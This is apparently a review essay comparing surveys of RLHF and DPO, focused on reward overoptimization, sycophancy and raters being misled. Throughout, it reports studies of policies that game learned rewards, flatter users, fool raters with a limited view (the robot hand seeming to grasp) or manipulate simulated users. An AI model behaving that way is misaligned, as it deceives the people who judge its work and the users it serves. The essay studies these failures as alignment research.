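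| Better feedback data costs more | Diverse, high-quality examples take more effort |
| Richer types of feedback are less efficient | Richer annotations take more effort |
| Reward functions represent one person's values badly | Nobody can model context perfectly |
| One reward function can't represent a diverse society | This is a limitation of AI alignment in general |
| Reward models generalize wrongly from correct labels | A finite sample can't represent unlimited possibilities |
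| Optimizing an imperfect reward leads to hacking | Hacking is always possible with an imperfect reward model |
| Policies can fail in deployment despite correct rewards | A finite sample can't represent unlimited possibilities |
| Optimal agents tend to seek power | Power is useful to agents |

Some of these reasons show only that a failure is possible. Any system that learns from a finite sample can go wrong on a new case, whether or not it uses RLHF, but that doesn't show how often it will. Casper and colleagues base three of their labels on this kind of reasoning and call two of them "marginal," but not the one for reward hacking.

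Other reasons concern cost. The survey illustrates the tradeoff between rich and efficient feedback with two types of action. Raters always recognize that an action of type A is worth 1. They recognize only 40 percent of the time that an action of type B is worth 10, and otherwise value it at 0. In direct comparisons A wins 60 percent of the time, so the reward model learns to score A higher, although B averages 4 even by the raters' own valuations. Numerical ratings would record how much better B sometimes is, but they take more thought, and people use scales inconsistently. A developer with a larger budget could collect both kinds of feedback and would still be using RLHF, so it is odd to claim that only a different method could overcome this problem.

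Elsewhere, the survey gives problems the opposite label for similar reasons. Appendix B classes the high cost of evaluating reward models as tractable because developers can address it with "thorough and expensive evaluations." It also classes simple human mistakes as tractable, though it says nobody can fully eliminate them, but it classes the misleading of raters as fundamental because nobody can fully overcome human fallibility.

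The phrase about optimization pressure hints at a good argument for treating raters' mistakes and the misleading of raters differently. Random mistakes partly cancel out over many comparisons, but a policy trained on people's judgments will tend to find the mistakes they make consistently and produce more outputs that exploit them. Collecting more judgments of the same kind won't remove these consistent mistakes. By this argument, the case for a fundamental limit is strongest where people can't judge well even with time, training and assistance, and weakest where they are merely in a hurry.

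Another difficulty with the definition is that the alternatives may also fail to solve a problem that RLHF can't solve. Casper and colleagues define RLHF as a combination of collecting feedback, fitting a reward model and optimizing a policy. On a strict reading, this excludes DPO, which fits no separate reward model, and they list DPO among the supervised methods that can complement or replace reinforcement learning. But a developer who switched to DPO would still depend on the same raters, and Rafailov and colleagues later found that DPO overoptimizes too. Casper and colleagues write that many of the problems belong to machine learning or AI alignment as a whole, and they state that the limitation concerning the diversity of human values is not specific to RLHF.

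Labeling each problem by what has to change would be more useful. Overoptimization requires changing the reward model and how hard the policy is optimized against it, while the misleading of raters requires changing the judgments themselves. The survey contains the material for this distinction, but it uses "fundamental" for both cases.

Appendix B of the September 2023 text almost certainly omits a "not" where it states that, although better methods can alleviate many of the fundamental problems, "they could be fully addressed with RLHF." The next sentence advises developers to avoid or compensate for these problems, and Section 6 states that RLHF cannot fully solve them. Casper repeats this in his summary, published the same month. Section 6 is therefore a better source for quoting the survey's position.

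### Layered safety measures

Casper and colleagues expect RLHF to remain important and see its tractable problems as a reason for "concerted work and optimism." They mainly recommend layering it with other safety measures that don't share the same weaknesses. These include training on inputs designed to cause bad behavior, evaluations by both the developer and second parties, and tools for examining a model's internal workings. The journal version's abstract reflects this emphasis by replacing the preprint's "multi-faceted" approach with a "multi-layered" one.

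The recommendation follows most clearly from the third failure. Casper et al. warn that because RLHF optimizes for human approval, people will struggle to notice many of its failures. A developer can't expect to catch them by asking the same kind of people to approve the finished model. The survey makes the same point about reward models, which developers usually both train and evaluate using human approval, so errors in training tend to recur in evaluation.

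Casper et al. admit that layers with different weaknesses may be hard to find, since many of RLHF's problems aren't unique to it. AI-assisted feedback, which they discuss, is an example. AI tools can help people judge outputs, but people disagreed with AI feedback in up to 10, 22 and 46 percent of cases in three sets of experiments, and someone still has to make sure that the assisting model is trustworthy. Later evidence also supports caution about tools for examining models, since the probe Wen and colleagues tried did little better than chance. Layers may still reduce the risk, but developers would have to test whether they fail together.

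### What developers should disclose

The survey's other main proposal is disclosure, either to the public or privately to auditors when details could help someone misuse a model. Casper and colleagues list 11 items:

- **Human feedback:** the pretraining process and data, how the developer selected and trained raters, how it chose examples for them to judge, what type of feedback it used, and how it checked quality and consistency.
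- **Reward model:** the loss function, including how it treats disagreement between raters, and the results of evaluations.
- **Policy:** the results of evaluations, including tests of risky capabilities such as deceiving people.
- **Wider safety measures:** audits, expected risks, and plans for monitoring and correcting failures after release.

These items would help an outsider look for the causes of sycophancy and the misleading of raters. How raters were chosen and what they saw affects both failures, and a loss function that treats disagreement as noise can hide a minority who noticed an error. The list is less suited to overoptimization because it doesn't explicitly cover how far the policy moved from the reference model, or whether human judges or another independent measure still showed improvement at the end of training. An auditor could therefore learn a lot about a reward model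 without learning whether the developer had optimized against it for too long.

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 shows how the list might work in practice. Casper and colleagues had warned that cost would push companies to collect free feedback from product users, and that this could bias the data. OpenAI's added reward signal came from users' ratings, and the company explained this only after it had begun to withdraw the update. An account of the feedback used and a list of the evaluations would have let an auditor see that OpenAI was training on users' approval without testing for sycophancy. OpenAI already had this information and released the update anyway, so disclosure would have helped only if the auditor had spotted the gap and OpenAI had acted on the warning.

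Casper and colleagues do not say who should require disclosure or what should follow from a bad report, and they describe detailed policy as beyond the scope of the paper. They note that the US Federal Trade Commission asked OpenAI similar questions in 2023, but only after problems with ChatGPT had appeared.

### Responses from readers and authors

The authors announced the survey on the forum LessWrong in *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF*. One reader questioned whether the case for transparency was any stronger for RLHF than for other safety techniques. The reply was that transparency's core advantages aren't unique to RLHF, but that some of the items on the list are. That seems right, because the selection of raters is relevant only to methods that use them, while any developer could publish audits and monitoring plans. Another reader listed recent papers that the survey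 had left out, some of them his own, and the authors said they would consider adding them. A third reader welcomed the survey because he had mostly seen short, informal answers about what was wrong with RLHF.

In the same post, the authors wrote that RLHF had undergone a sort of "capabilities capture," in that it had done more to make AI systems capable than safe. Casper makes a similar observation in his summary but adds that the authors don't argue that this is good or bad. Speaking for himself, he writes that the longer he studies RLHF, the less sure he is that its use in deployed models is a sign of a healthy safety field. He is particularly concerned that many failures of deployed chatbots had escaped the companies' own safety evaluations. This concern is as much about how companies test their models as about RLHF, and it supports the survey's case for outside audits better than its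 case that RLHF has fundamental limits.

Some later work has tested claims that the survey could only argue for. Micah Carroll, one of its contributors, went on to work on the experiments in which chatbots learned to manipulate simulated users, and on the critique of Wen and colleagues' study. The experiments support the survey's claim that training on approval can reward misleading behavior, while the critique casts doubt on the size of the effect in ordinary RLHF. The survey appeared as a poster at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2025. By then the studies by Sharma and colleagues and by Wen and colleagues were out, so readers who want the state of the evidence need both in addition to the 2023 text.

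## Kaufmann et al., a survey organized by method

Kaufmann and colleagues posted *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* in December 2023, five months after Casper and colleagues posted their list of problems. They explain how to carry out RLHF, one component at a time, and mostly discuss its failures alongside the techniques for dealing with them. They refer readers to Casper and colleagues for the broader objections to RLHF.

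### Versions and scope

Kaufmann and colleagues revised the survey in April 2024 and published the journal version in July 2025. In the April 2024 version, they wrote that language models "are not the primary focus of this work" and concentrated on control, which means training agents such as robots and game players to act. In the abstract of the journal version, they still promise the fullest coverage of control and robotics, but they also announce a dedicated section on language models, which the April 2024 version lacks. The details below come from the April 2024 version, so criticisms of them may not apply to the later text.

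Kaufmann and colleagues focus on methods in which people keep giving feedback while the policy trains. In these methods, the reward model changes along with the policy, unlike in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, so overoptimization looks like the result of updating the reward model too rarely.

The chapters cover types of feedback, label collection, reward model training and policy training, followed by theory and applications. None is devoted to limitations. In a table, the authors compare their survey with seven earlier works by whether each covers five topics: feedback beyond comparisons, label collection, reward model training, theory, and applications and benchmarks. Failures of RLHF aren't among the topics, so Casper and colleagues get no credit for covering them, even though the table describes their focus as open issues. The table also marks their survey as leaving out theory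 and label collection. The mark for label collection seems harsh, because Casper and colleagues discuss how developers select and train raters.

### Reward hacking as a reason to use RLHF

Kaufmann and colleagues first discuss reward hacking in their introduction, as a problem with reward functions that engineers write by hand. Their examples include agents that collected intermediate rewards without reaching the goal, and others that left a game early to avoid negative rewards. They warn that similar errors in a care robot or a self-driving car could injure people. They present RLHF as a promising response because human feedback is often closer to the true goal than a hand-written rule, and developers can refine a learned reward as the agent trains.

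That is a fair account of why people use RLHF, but a reader could take it to mean that RLHF eliminates reward hacking. Kaufmann et al. therefore add that the effectiveness of RLHF in solving such problems "is debated." As possible pitfalls, they note that an agent might manipulate its human teacher into giving feedback that is easier to optimize, or learn to exploit errors in human judgment.

Misleading a rater and changing the rater's standards are different dangers. A robot that has to tidy a room could mislead the rater by pushing the mess under the bed, where the rater won't see it. Or it could get the rater used to messier rooms, so that the rater sincerely approves of less tidying.

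Kaufmann and colleagues cite work on both dangers but describe no experiments in this passage, so readers can't tell whether either had already occurred. They refer readers to Casper and colleagues for details and conclude that RLHF is still "an important early step" toward aligning agents with human values.

### Overoptimization as a training problem

The chapter on types of feedback describes one cause of overoptimization. Kaufmann and colleagues cite Tien and colleagues (2023) for the finding that reward models trained on comparisons can give credit to irrelevant features, because a comparison of two outputs conveys little information. A policy could exploit this error, but Kaufmann and colleagues present it there only as a weakness of comparisons.

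Kaufmann and colleagues discuss overoptimization mainly in a subsection on updating the reward model during training. They write that Christiano and colleagues showed the importance of such updates, and that Gao and colleagues confirmed it by showing that overoptimizing a reward model trained offline worsens performance. This is roughly right, but it doesn't give the size of the effect or mention that Gao and colleagues measured performance with a gold reward model. Gao and colleagues also calculated the benefit of updating the reward model without testing it.

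Kaufmann and colleagues describe a more direct comparison by Abramson and colleagues (2022), who got better results when they repeatedly improved the reward model than when they trained it once, and whose agents sometimes did better than people. The survey also cites this work as an example of overoptimization, because training on a reward function made an agent worse. But that reward function was engineered, so the example shows little about rewards learned from feedback.

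The survey also describes a limitation of updating the reward model. McKinney and colleagues (2022) showed that a reward model trained alongside one policy may not work for training a completely new policy. A plausible reason is that the feedback covered only the kinds of behavior the first policy produced. Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that improving the accuracy of reward models in general isn't enough.

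Kaufmann et al. then list three kinds of solution. Developers can update the reward model more often with feedback on the current policy's behavior, improve the reward model itself (for instance with an ensemble), or constrain the policy's training.

The survey is most useful on how to collect new feedback. People can judge only a small share of what a policy does, and the survey compares about 20 approaches to choosing what to show them. A developer can favor recent behavior, for example, because feedback on situations the policy never reaches is wasted. Some developers choose the pairs for which the predicted answer is most uncertain on average. Kaufmann and colleagues warn against this because such pairs tend to be nearly equal in quality, which makes them the hardest to judge. They also report that choosing pairs at random has worked surprisingly well in some studies.

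Kaufmann and colleagues return to overoptimization in the chapter on training the policy, in two short paragraphs on inaccurate rewards. They cite Gao and colleagues again, this time only for the fact that overoptimization can happen. They suggest keeping the policy close to human demonstrations. Abramson and colleagues found this important in some cases, particularly for deciding when an agent should speak, but not in all. Kaufmann and colleagues also mention methods that maximize the reward only up to a threshold.

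This passage leaves out Gao and colleagues' finding that a KL penalty did no better than stopping early, so a reader may think that keeping the policy close to its starting point solves overoptimization.

### How the arrangement frames the failure

Kaufmann and colleagues discuss overoptimization in chapters about components of RLHF, and each time they go on to suggest changes to the component. They call these changes "solutions" without reporting how much any of them helps. This frames overoptimization as an engineering problem, though they never argue in these passages that engineers can eliminate it.

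A failure that involves several components doesn't fit this structure well. Overoptimization depends on both the reward model and the policy, so Kaufmann et al. discuss it in two chapters linked by cross-references. An engineer who reads only the chapter on policy training will find the advice about staying close to demonstrations, but not the result from McKinney and colleagues.

The section on evaluating reward models has a similar gap. In the rollout method, researchers train a policy on the learned reward and then score its behavior with the true reward. This is close to what Gao and colleagues did with their gold model, and it can reveal overoptimization, but researchers must already know the true reward. Kaufmann et al. suggest that a person could examine the agent's behavior instead. A person watching from the same camera angle as the raters would not have noticed that the robot hand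 only appeared to grasp an object.

### Raters' mistakes as a labeling problem

The section on human labeling draws heavily on psychology. People often form preferences while answering questions, so the wording and order of the questions can change the answers. The beginning and end of a video clip may influence a rater too much. Raters also get tired, and those who see other people's answers may shift their own toward them.

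At the end of this discussion, Kaufmann and colleagues come close to describing the misleading of raters. They cite Hosking and colleagues (2024), who found that people judging language model outputs tend to favor assertiveness over factuality, because facts are hard to check without help. They compare this to an agent whose behavior looked good only from the camera angle available to the raters. This is evidently the robot hand, which they credit to Amodei and colleagues (2017), probably OpenAI's original post. They explain why the behavior misled raters, but not what the robot had to do or how often it misled them.

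The comparison blurs a difference between the two cases. Hosking and colleagues' finding concerns what raters prefer, whereas the robot hand shows what a policy can learn when raters have a limited view. Training can also amplify the preference for assertive answers, as it can a preference for agreement. Kaufmann et al. treat both cases as problems with the quality of feedback, which directs attention to better questions and interfaces. These can help, as the white lines did for the robot hand, but the policy can still find whatever raters miss.

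The survey's mathematical model of raters has the same weakness. It extends the Bradley-Terry model with a "rationality coefficient" $\beta$, which has nothing to do with the $\beta$ of the KL penalty. For two outputs $A$ and $B$ with utilities $u_A$ and $u_B$, it reads

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-\beta\,(u_A - u_B)\big)}$$

A rater with a high $\beta$ nearly always picks the better output, and a rater with a $\beta$ of zero picks at random. No permitted value describes a rater who is wrong more often than right. Suppose raters choose a confident wrong answer over a hesitant correct one 60 percent of the time. With $\beta = 1$, a developer who fits this model will conclude that the wrong answer is better by about 0.41. If the developer assumes less reliable raters and sets $\beta = 0.5$, the gap grows to about 0.81. Changing $\beta$ rescales the scores but can't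 reverse their order.

Christiano and colleagues instead allowed for mistakes by assuming that raters answer at random in 10 percent of cases. In the same example, this gives a gap of about 0.45, still in favor of the wrong answer. Both approaches account for random mistakes but not for mistakes that most raters share.

Kaufmann and colleagues acknowledge that systematic biases challenge the usual models of human choice. They also note that these models have critics, citing a specific subsection of Casper and colleagues' survey, and here too they follow the objection with a description of several alternatives.

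Kaufmann and colleagues report effect sizes more carefully when they discuss agreement between people. In early work on language models by Ziegler and colleagues (2020), researchers agreed with one another on about 60 percent of comparisons among four outputs, where guessing would give 25 percent. They agreed with the paid raters on only 38 or 46 percent, depending on the task. Kaufmann and colleagues add that a larger dataset is still generally better, since Stiennon and colleagues found that removing low-confidence labels usually didn't help. That advice makes sense if raters make random errors, but not if they tend to make the same ones.

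The section on human labeling doesn't mention sycophancy, although Perez and colleagues and Sharma and colleagues had published their studies by then. It mentions conflict avoidance, but only between raters who work together. The survey may discuss sycophancy elsewhere, and the journal version's section on language models would be a natural place for it.

### Referring limitations to another survey

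Kaufmann and colleagues had good reasons to refer readers to Casper and colleagues for the limitations. Their own text runs to about 55 pages before the concluding chapter, and Casper and colleagues had just covered the limitations at length. Surveys routinely do this, and Kaufmann and colleagues do the same for explainable AI and for learning rewards from demonstrations. They name two of the pitfalls before making the referral, which is in the introduction, where readers are likely to see it. An engineer who reads both surveys gets more detail on methods and problems than a single survey of the same length could offer.

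But overoptimization and misled raters, unlike the neighboring subject of explainable AI, are part of how RLHF works, so readers need to know about them when they choose a technique. Kaufmann and colleagues instead recommend Casper and colleagues' survey as further reading for people who already know the topic from their own survey. They also say it focuses particularly on "security, governance, and transparency," which undersells its technical content and might lead an engineer to skip it as a paper about policy.

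Kaufmann and colleagues refer readers to Casper and colleagues for more on overoptimization, but that survey also omits the important experiment by Gao and colleagues. Someone who reads both surveys still won't learn how the experiment was designed or how large the effect was.

The evidence in Casper and colleagues' survey can also go out of date. The survey predates the experiment by Wen and colleagues, for example. Referring readers to it works for the general argument, but authors who rely on it also have to check later research.

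Limited space doesn't fully excuse the missing details. Kaufmann et al. could have kept the referral and added one sentence about the limits of the KL penalty to the chapter on policy training, so that readers would know the technique's main weakness before using it.

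## Two reviews in ACM Computing Surveys

Kaufmann and colleagues left most of the objections to RLHF to another survey. *RLHF Deciphered*, by Shreyas Chaudhari and colleagues, organizes its analysis of the whole method around one objection, that the learned reward may be wrong. *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, by Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024), covers similar topics by following human preferences through training. The peer-reviewed journal *ACM Computing Surveys* published the first review in September 2025 and the second in 2026. They had appeared as preprints in April and June 2024, before several of the most important experiments.

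### From an ideal reward to a learned one

Chaudhari and colleagues begin by arguing that researchers keep adjusting the parts of RLHF without examining what the method assumes. They count DPO among these adjustments and describe the research as "stuck in a local minima." In their account, RLHF assumes that a user's goal can be expressed as a function that gives every output a number, and that a machine learning model can approximate that function.

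They call the ideal function the oracular reward, $R^\star(c,o)$, where $c$ is the prompt and $o$ the output. It governs the feedback people give, and a policy that maximized it would reflect the preferences in that feedback. They concede that nobody may be able to observe or learn it, and they cite Knox and colleagues (2022) for a challenge to the idea that it exists at all. What the developer has is a learned reward, $R_\phi$. A policy $\pi$ therefore has two average scores:

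$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[R^\star(c,o)\big], \qquad \hat{J}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[R_\phi(c,o)\big]$$

RLHF is supposed to raise $J$, but according to Chaudhari and colleagues, developers can only verify that $\hat{J}$ has risen, which may mean little if the reward model is inaccurate. This is a good description of overoptimization, in which $\hat{J}$ rises while $J$ falls, but it is too pessimistic about what developers can check. If $R^\star$ is whatever governs people's feedback, new human comparisons give information about it, and Stiennon and colleagues used such comparisons to find out when their summaries got worse.

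Human feedback reveals little of the ideal reward $R^\star$. Even if the developer could recover it exactly for every output that people have rated, many different reward models would fit those values perfectly and disagree about everything else. Chaudhari and colleagues measure the problem with two fractions, the share of possible prompts that people have given feedback on and the share of possible outputs to those prompts that people have rated. Both are tiny. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{45}$ possible replies of just ten tokens, and the InstructGPT raters ranked at most nine replies to a prompt.

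These fractions explain why a reward model has to extrapolate, but not how large its errors will be. Nearly all of the $10^{45}$ strings are gibberish, and the fraction would be close to zero for any dataset that people could collect. Aouad and colleagues found that reward models trained on 300,000 comparisons do better than those trained on 600, and the fraction can't explain that difference. To estimate the errors, a developer needs to know how closely the rated outputs resemble those the policy will produce.

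### The limits of the reward model

Chaudhari and colleagues name three limits:

- **Misgeneralization:** the reward model gives wrong scores to prompts and outputs unlike those in its training data.
- **Sparse feedback:** the policy gets a reward only when it has finished an output, because people rarely judge half a sentence.
- **Misspecification:** the reward model averages over everybody who gave feedback and returns one number, although people disagree and one person's preferences can vary.

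Overoptimization belongs under misgeneralization, which they call "one of the primary causes of phenomena like 'reward hacking' and 'hallucinations'." Sparse feedback is a different problem that makes training slower and more demanding, and they suggest rewarding parts of an output to speed up training. Faster training would help the policy learn a good reward, but presumably also exploit a bad one.

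Their analysis of imperfect rewards uses the formula for the best possible policy under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$. An example with made-up numbers shows how overoptimization follows from this formula. Suppose the starting policy answers a prompt with an ordinary reply 79.9 percent of the time, a good reply 20 percent of the time, and an odd reply 0.1 percent of the time. The true rewards of these replies are 0, 1, and −1, respectively. The reward model scores ordinary and good replies correctly, but its training data contained no odd replies, and it scores them 2.

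| $\beta$ | Share of odd replies | Average learned reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| 0.2 | 42% | 1.40 | 0.15 |
| 0.1 | 99% | 1.99 | −0.98 |

When the penalty is weak, one wrong score on a very rare reply is enough to ruin the policy. Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that a stronger penalty reduces the harm from wrong rewards but also lowers performance, because it keeps the policy close to the pretrained model. A stronger penalty always lowers performance when the policy is trained on the ideal reward, but with a learned reward, strengthening a weak penalty can improve performance. In the example, raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.5 greatly increases the true reward, while raising it from 0.5 to 1 reduces the true reward somewhat.

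They also try to quantify the loss. Their formula for the gap between a policy trained on the ideal reward and one trained on the learned reward is

$$\Delta J \propto \sum_{c \in C',\; o} d(c)\,\pi_{\text{pre}}(o\mid c)\,\left|\,e^{R^\star(c,o)/\beta} - e^{R_\phi(c,o)/\beta}\,\right| R^\star(c,o)$$

where $C'$ is the set of prompts absent from the reward model's training data, $d(c)$ is how often each prompt occurs, and $\pi_{\text{pre}}$ is the pretrained model.

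One weakness of this formula, as written in the preprint, is that it adds up losses only over new prompts. It would therefore give no loss in the example above if raters had judged some ordinary and good replies to that prompt. Yet one of the preprint's figures illustrates that a reward model can misjudge unseen outputs to a familiar prompt. This case matters a lot for overoptimization because training moves the policy toward unfamiliar outputs.

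The formula also leaves out the constant that makes each policy's probabilities add up to one. Suppose the reward model scores every reply to a new prompt exactly one point too high. Only differences between scores affect the policies, so the two behave identically and nothing is lost, yet the formula gives a positive gap if the true rewards are positive. The formula is therefore safer as an illustration of how errors grow when $\beta$ is small than as a measure of the damage, and anyone quoting it should check the journal's version.

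### An engineering remedy for a fundamental complaint

Despite their opening complaint, Chaudhari and colleagues mostly propose to overcome the reward model's limit through better engineering rather than replace RLHF. They write that "a large fraction of future research must focus on improving the reward model," and that language models trained with RLHF need additional safety measures.

They defend reinforcement learning by comparing it with supervised finetuning, which learns only from examples of good outputs. Reinforcement learning lets the policy try its own outputs and learn from the bad ones too. But their comparison uses the ideal reward $R^\star$, which no developer has. With a learned reward, exploration leads the policy to outputs that the reward model was not trained on, and training reinforces any that the reward model overrates. They say that the benefits depend on an accurate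 reward, but not that exploration itself makes accuracy harder to maintain.

The review's analysis covers the mathematics more fully than the evidence on overoptimization. It states that the KL penalty "helps prevent overoptimization of an imperfect reward model," but cites no experiment and gives no effect size. It also omits Gao and colleagues' finding that the penalty was no better than stopping early. It discusses reward hacking under limitations and the penalty under training methods, and it concludes that choosing $\beta$ involves a trade-off. These answers to the four reporting questions apply to the analysis, which is followed by a long literature review with its own section on the limitations of RLHF-trained models.

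### Sycophancy and misled raters

Sycophancy only partly fits the scheme. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that a reward model might learn, from cases where the user was right, to reward agreement everywhere. That would be misgeneralization in the sense Chaudhari and colleagues describe.

But some raters may like flattery. The oracular reward would then give flattery a high score, since by definition it determines what raters choose. A reward model that learned this would be accurate, and a flattering policy would count as aligned. The passage that makes the oracular reward the standard for alignment also lists helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty as the qualities evaluators look for. A flattering falsehood can earn a high oracular reward and still be dishonest, and the analysis provides no way to resolve this conflict.

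A reward can also be misspecified when it averages the views of raters who disagree. Suppose that six out of ten raters value a flattering reply at 1 and four value it at −1. The average is 0.2, which indicates a mild approval that none of them felt. Chaudhari and colleagues suggest that a distribution of rewards would represent people better than a single number. The distribution would record the four objections, but it would change the policy only if the developer used them, for example by penalizing replies that divide raters. If all ten raters liked the flattery, the distribution would show no disagreement.

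One of the assumptions in Chaudhari and colleagues' analysis rules out the misleading of raters. They assume that, for every output people have rated, the method "accurately maps back human feedback to the oracular reward." If the oracular reward means what the rater approves of, then a wrong answer that fools the rater deserves its high score. If it means what the rater really wants, then the assumption implies that raters are never fooled.

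Lang and colleagues' account of raters who see only part of what happened supplies the missing distinction. If $G$ is the true value of an output and $G_{\text{obs}}$ is its value in the eyes of the rater, then the reward model's total error is

$$R_\phi - G = (R_\phi - G_{\text{obs}}) + (G_{\text{obs}} - G)$$

The first bracketed term is the reward model's failure to predict the rater, and the second is the rater's mistake. Chaudhari and colleagues analyze the first in detail and set the second to zero. More feedback of the same kind can shrink the first term but not the second. Their analysis is therefore useful to a developer who wants to limit overoptimization, but it falsely reassures one who worries about wrong answers that convince raters.

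Two of their remarks about raters overlook the errors that raters fail to notice. They write that developers must train raters to agree with one another so that the assumptions about the oracular reward hold. Agreement makes the feedback more consistent, but raters can all miss the same error, and training them to use the same criteria could make this more likely. They also write that honesty is easier to evaluate objectively than helpfulness. A factual question has a right answer, but the raters in Wen and colleagues' experiment still approved many wrong ones.

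### Following preferences instead of rewards

Jiang and colleagues organize their review around human preferences. They sort feedback by source and format, compare ways of modeling preferences, group training methods by objective, and review how researchers evaluate the resulting models. They say they chose this focus because researchers have paid too little attention to how preferences get into language models, which may keep them from understanding the limitations.

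This order has an advantage over one centered on the reward model because it starts with the people who give the feedback. Raters' preference for agreement would come up under the sources of feedback, as would the difference between paid raters and users who rate replies to their own messages. Overoptimization arises between modeling and training. The misleading of raters concerns both the first stage and the last, since an evaluator who sees no more than the original raters did will probably miss the same errors. A developer could check the four stages in turn to find where each failure enters.

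The framework also relies on inferring people's intentions from their preferences. Jiang and colleagues describe preference learning as a way to align models with "human intentions," and they use the same standard for evaluation. In all three failures, preferences and intentions differ. Someone who asks whether a calculation is right intends to find out, even if they would enjoy hearing "yes." A survey that treats preferences as evidence of intentions needs to explain when that evidence is unreliable.

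Many people read only a survey's abstract, and the abstract by Jiang and colleagues doesn't name any of the three failures. It also includes no primary study or effect size, which is normal for an abstract. It refers to limitations as a reason for writing the review and ends with a promise of "our outlooks on the human intention alignment for LLMs", which fits both the engineering and the limit framing. The preprint abstract of *RLHF Deciphered* is more informative about limitations, because it lists the three limits and says that they affect a language model's performance. Even so, a newcomer couldn't tell from it that models flatter users or win approval for wrong answers.

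### Old evidence with a new date

Chaudhari and colleagues' journal article appeared about 17 months after its preprint, and Jiang and colleagues' at least a year and a half after. Both groups could have used Sharma and colleagues' study of sycophancy, which had come out in October 2023. Wen and colleagues' experiment with misled raters and the withdrawal of the GPT-4o update came after both preprints, so only the final articles could have reported them, if the authors made changes late enough. OpenAI withdrew the update less than five months before *RLHF Deciphered* appeared in the journal, and articles are often finished well before they are published.

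The journal abstract of *RLHF Deciphered* lists the same limits as the preprint's: incorrect generalization, misspecification and sparse feedback. The list still omits misled raters after peer review and the delay before publication, although there was experimental evidence for them by September 2025. We can't tell from the abstract whether the literature review includes newer studies, but a new citation there would not have changed the analysis's assumption that feedback is accurate.

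The delay affects the literature review more than the analysis. An argument about what a reward model can learn from limited data is as good in 2026 as in 2024, and reviewers have had time to check it for mistakes. A list of known failures goes out of date much faster. Since the two preprints, researchers have tested whether raters are fooled more often after RLHF, disputed that test, and traced much of sycophancy to stages before preference training.

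A reader in 2026 can easily misjudge how current these reviews are. "Chaudhari et al., 2025" looks newer than Wen and colleagues' 2024 experiment, but its argument is older. If the article doesn't mention a result, the reader may assume its authors judged the result unimportant, when it didn't yet exist as they were writing. The newest entries in a survey's reference list are a better guide to how recent its evidence is than its publication date.

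## Surveys of direct preference optimization and other alignment algorithms

After Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO in 2023, researchers published dozens of variants, and surveys soon appeared to help developers choose among them. Two share the main title *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*. Xiao and colleagues posted theirs in October 2024 and have since revised it to cover work up to September 2025, and Liu and colleagues posted theirs in March 2025. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, compare seven methods and advise practitioners on which to use. All three surveys are recent enough to have reported the main experiments on overoptimization, sycophancy and misled raters.

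### Why DPO seems to escape reward hacking

DPO starts from the formula for the best possible policy under a KL penalty. Solving that formula for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log Z(x) + \log \pi^*(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The term $\log Z(x)$ is the same for every reply to a message, so it cancels when two replies are compared. DPO puts what remains into the Bradley-Terry model and trains the policy to predict the raters' choices. The developer never trains a separate reward model, but reward hacking is still possible because the policy now contains the reward. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training makes a reply ten times as likely as it was in the reference model, the reply's implied reward rises by 0.23 relative to a reply whose probability didn't change. This implicit reward comes from the same limited comparisons that a separate reward model would learn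 from, and it can be just as wrong about unfamiliar replies.

The surveys tend to introduce DPO in a way that encourages the mistaken belief that it avoids overoptimization by doing without a separate reward model. Liu and colleagues list reward hacking among the difficulties of RLHF, then present methods that "bypass reward modeling" as the response. Xiao and colleagues do much the same, citing Casper and colleagues for reward hacking as a problem with explicit reward models. Raheja and Pochhi go further. They note that a reward model trained on finite data has to score unfamiliar replies, and write that DPO addresses this problem "by eliminating the reward model." Later in the survey, however, they report that DPO overoptimizes.

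Some broader surveys also describe DPO's advantages. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) attributes its popularity partly to the "elimination of reward modeling." It reports that DPO earned a reward of 0.72 on a sentiment task, compared with 0.53 for RLHF. A higher reward is an improvement only if the scorer measures what the developer wants, because an overoptimized policy also earns a high reward. Lu, Fang and colleagues (2025) are more careful in the introduction to *Alignment and Safety in Large Language Models*, crediting DPO with removing a complex training procedure and making training more stable and efficient. Those advantages don't depend on whether a policy can exploit the implicit reward.

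Surveys classify DPO differently. Xiao and colleagues call it "RL-free." *A Comprehensive Survey of LLM Alignment Techniques* (Wang, Bi and colleagues, 2024) covered it alongside RLHF. That survey is now titled *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, and its abstract counts DPO among methods based on reinforcement learning. Readers who see DPO classified as reinforcement learning are probably less likely to expect it to avoid the known problems of reinforcement learning.

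### What the surveys report about overoptimization

Xiao and colleagues contradict the belief most directly. They write that "reward hacking also exists in both RLHF and DPO," whether the reward model is explicit or implicit, and they make it one of the research questions that structure their survey. They also describe a mechanism that Yan and colleagues (2025) proposed, in which DPO can lower the probability of rejected replies too far and can shift that probability to unpredictable replies outside the data.

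The survey doesn't report how much training it takes before quality falls, or how far it falls. Its most relevant figure comes from Lin and colleagues (2024), who found that DPO's implicit reward was on average 3 percent less accurate than a separate reward model in five tests on unfamiliar data. That figure measures how well the reward ranks replies, but in the 2024 experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, ranking accuracy was almost useless for judging the quality of a DPO policy's outputs. Neither those experiments nor the earlier ones by Gao and colleagues appear in the survey's main text or its reference list.

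Liu and colleagues write that "Offline DPO methods often suffer from reward over-optimization," and explain that outputs tend to get worse as the policy moves away from the reference model. This is accurate, but they give no figures for how often it happens or how much worse the outputs get. Elsewhere they also use "over-optimization" to mean poor performance on inputs unlike the training data, and a policy that gives replies a higher probability without improving in quality. These problems may be related, but a newcomer couldn't tell from the survey whether they are one failure or several.

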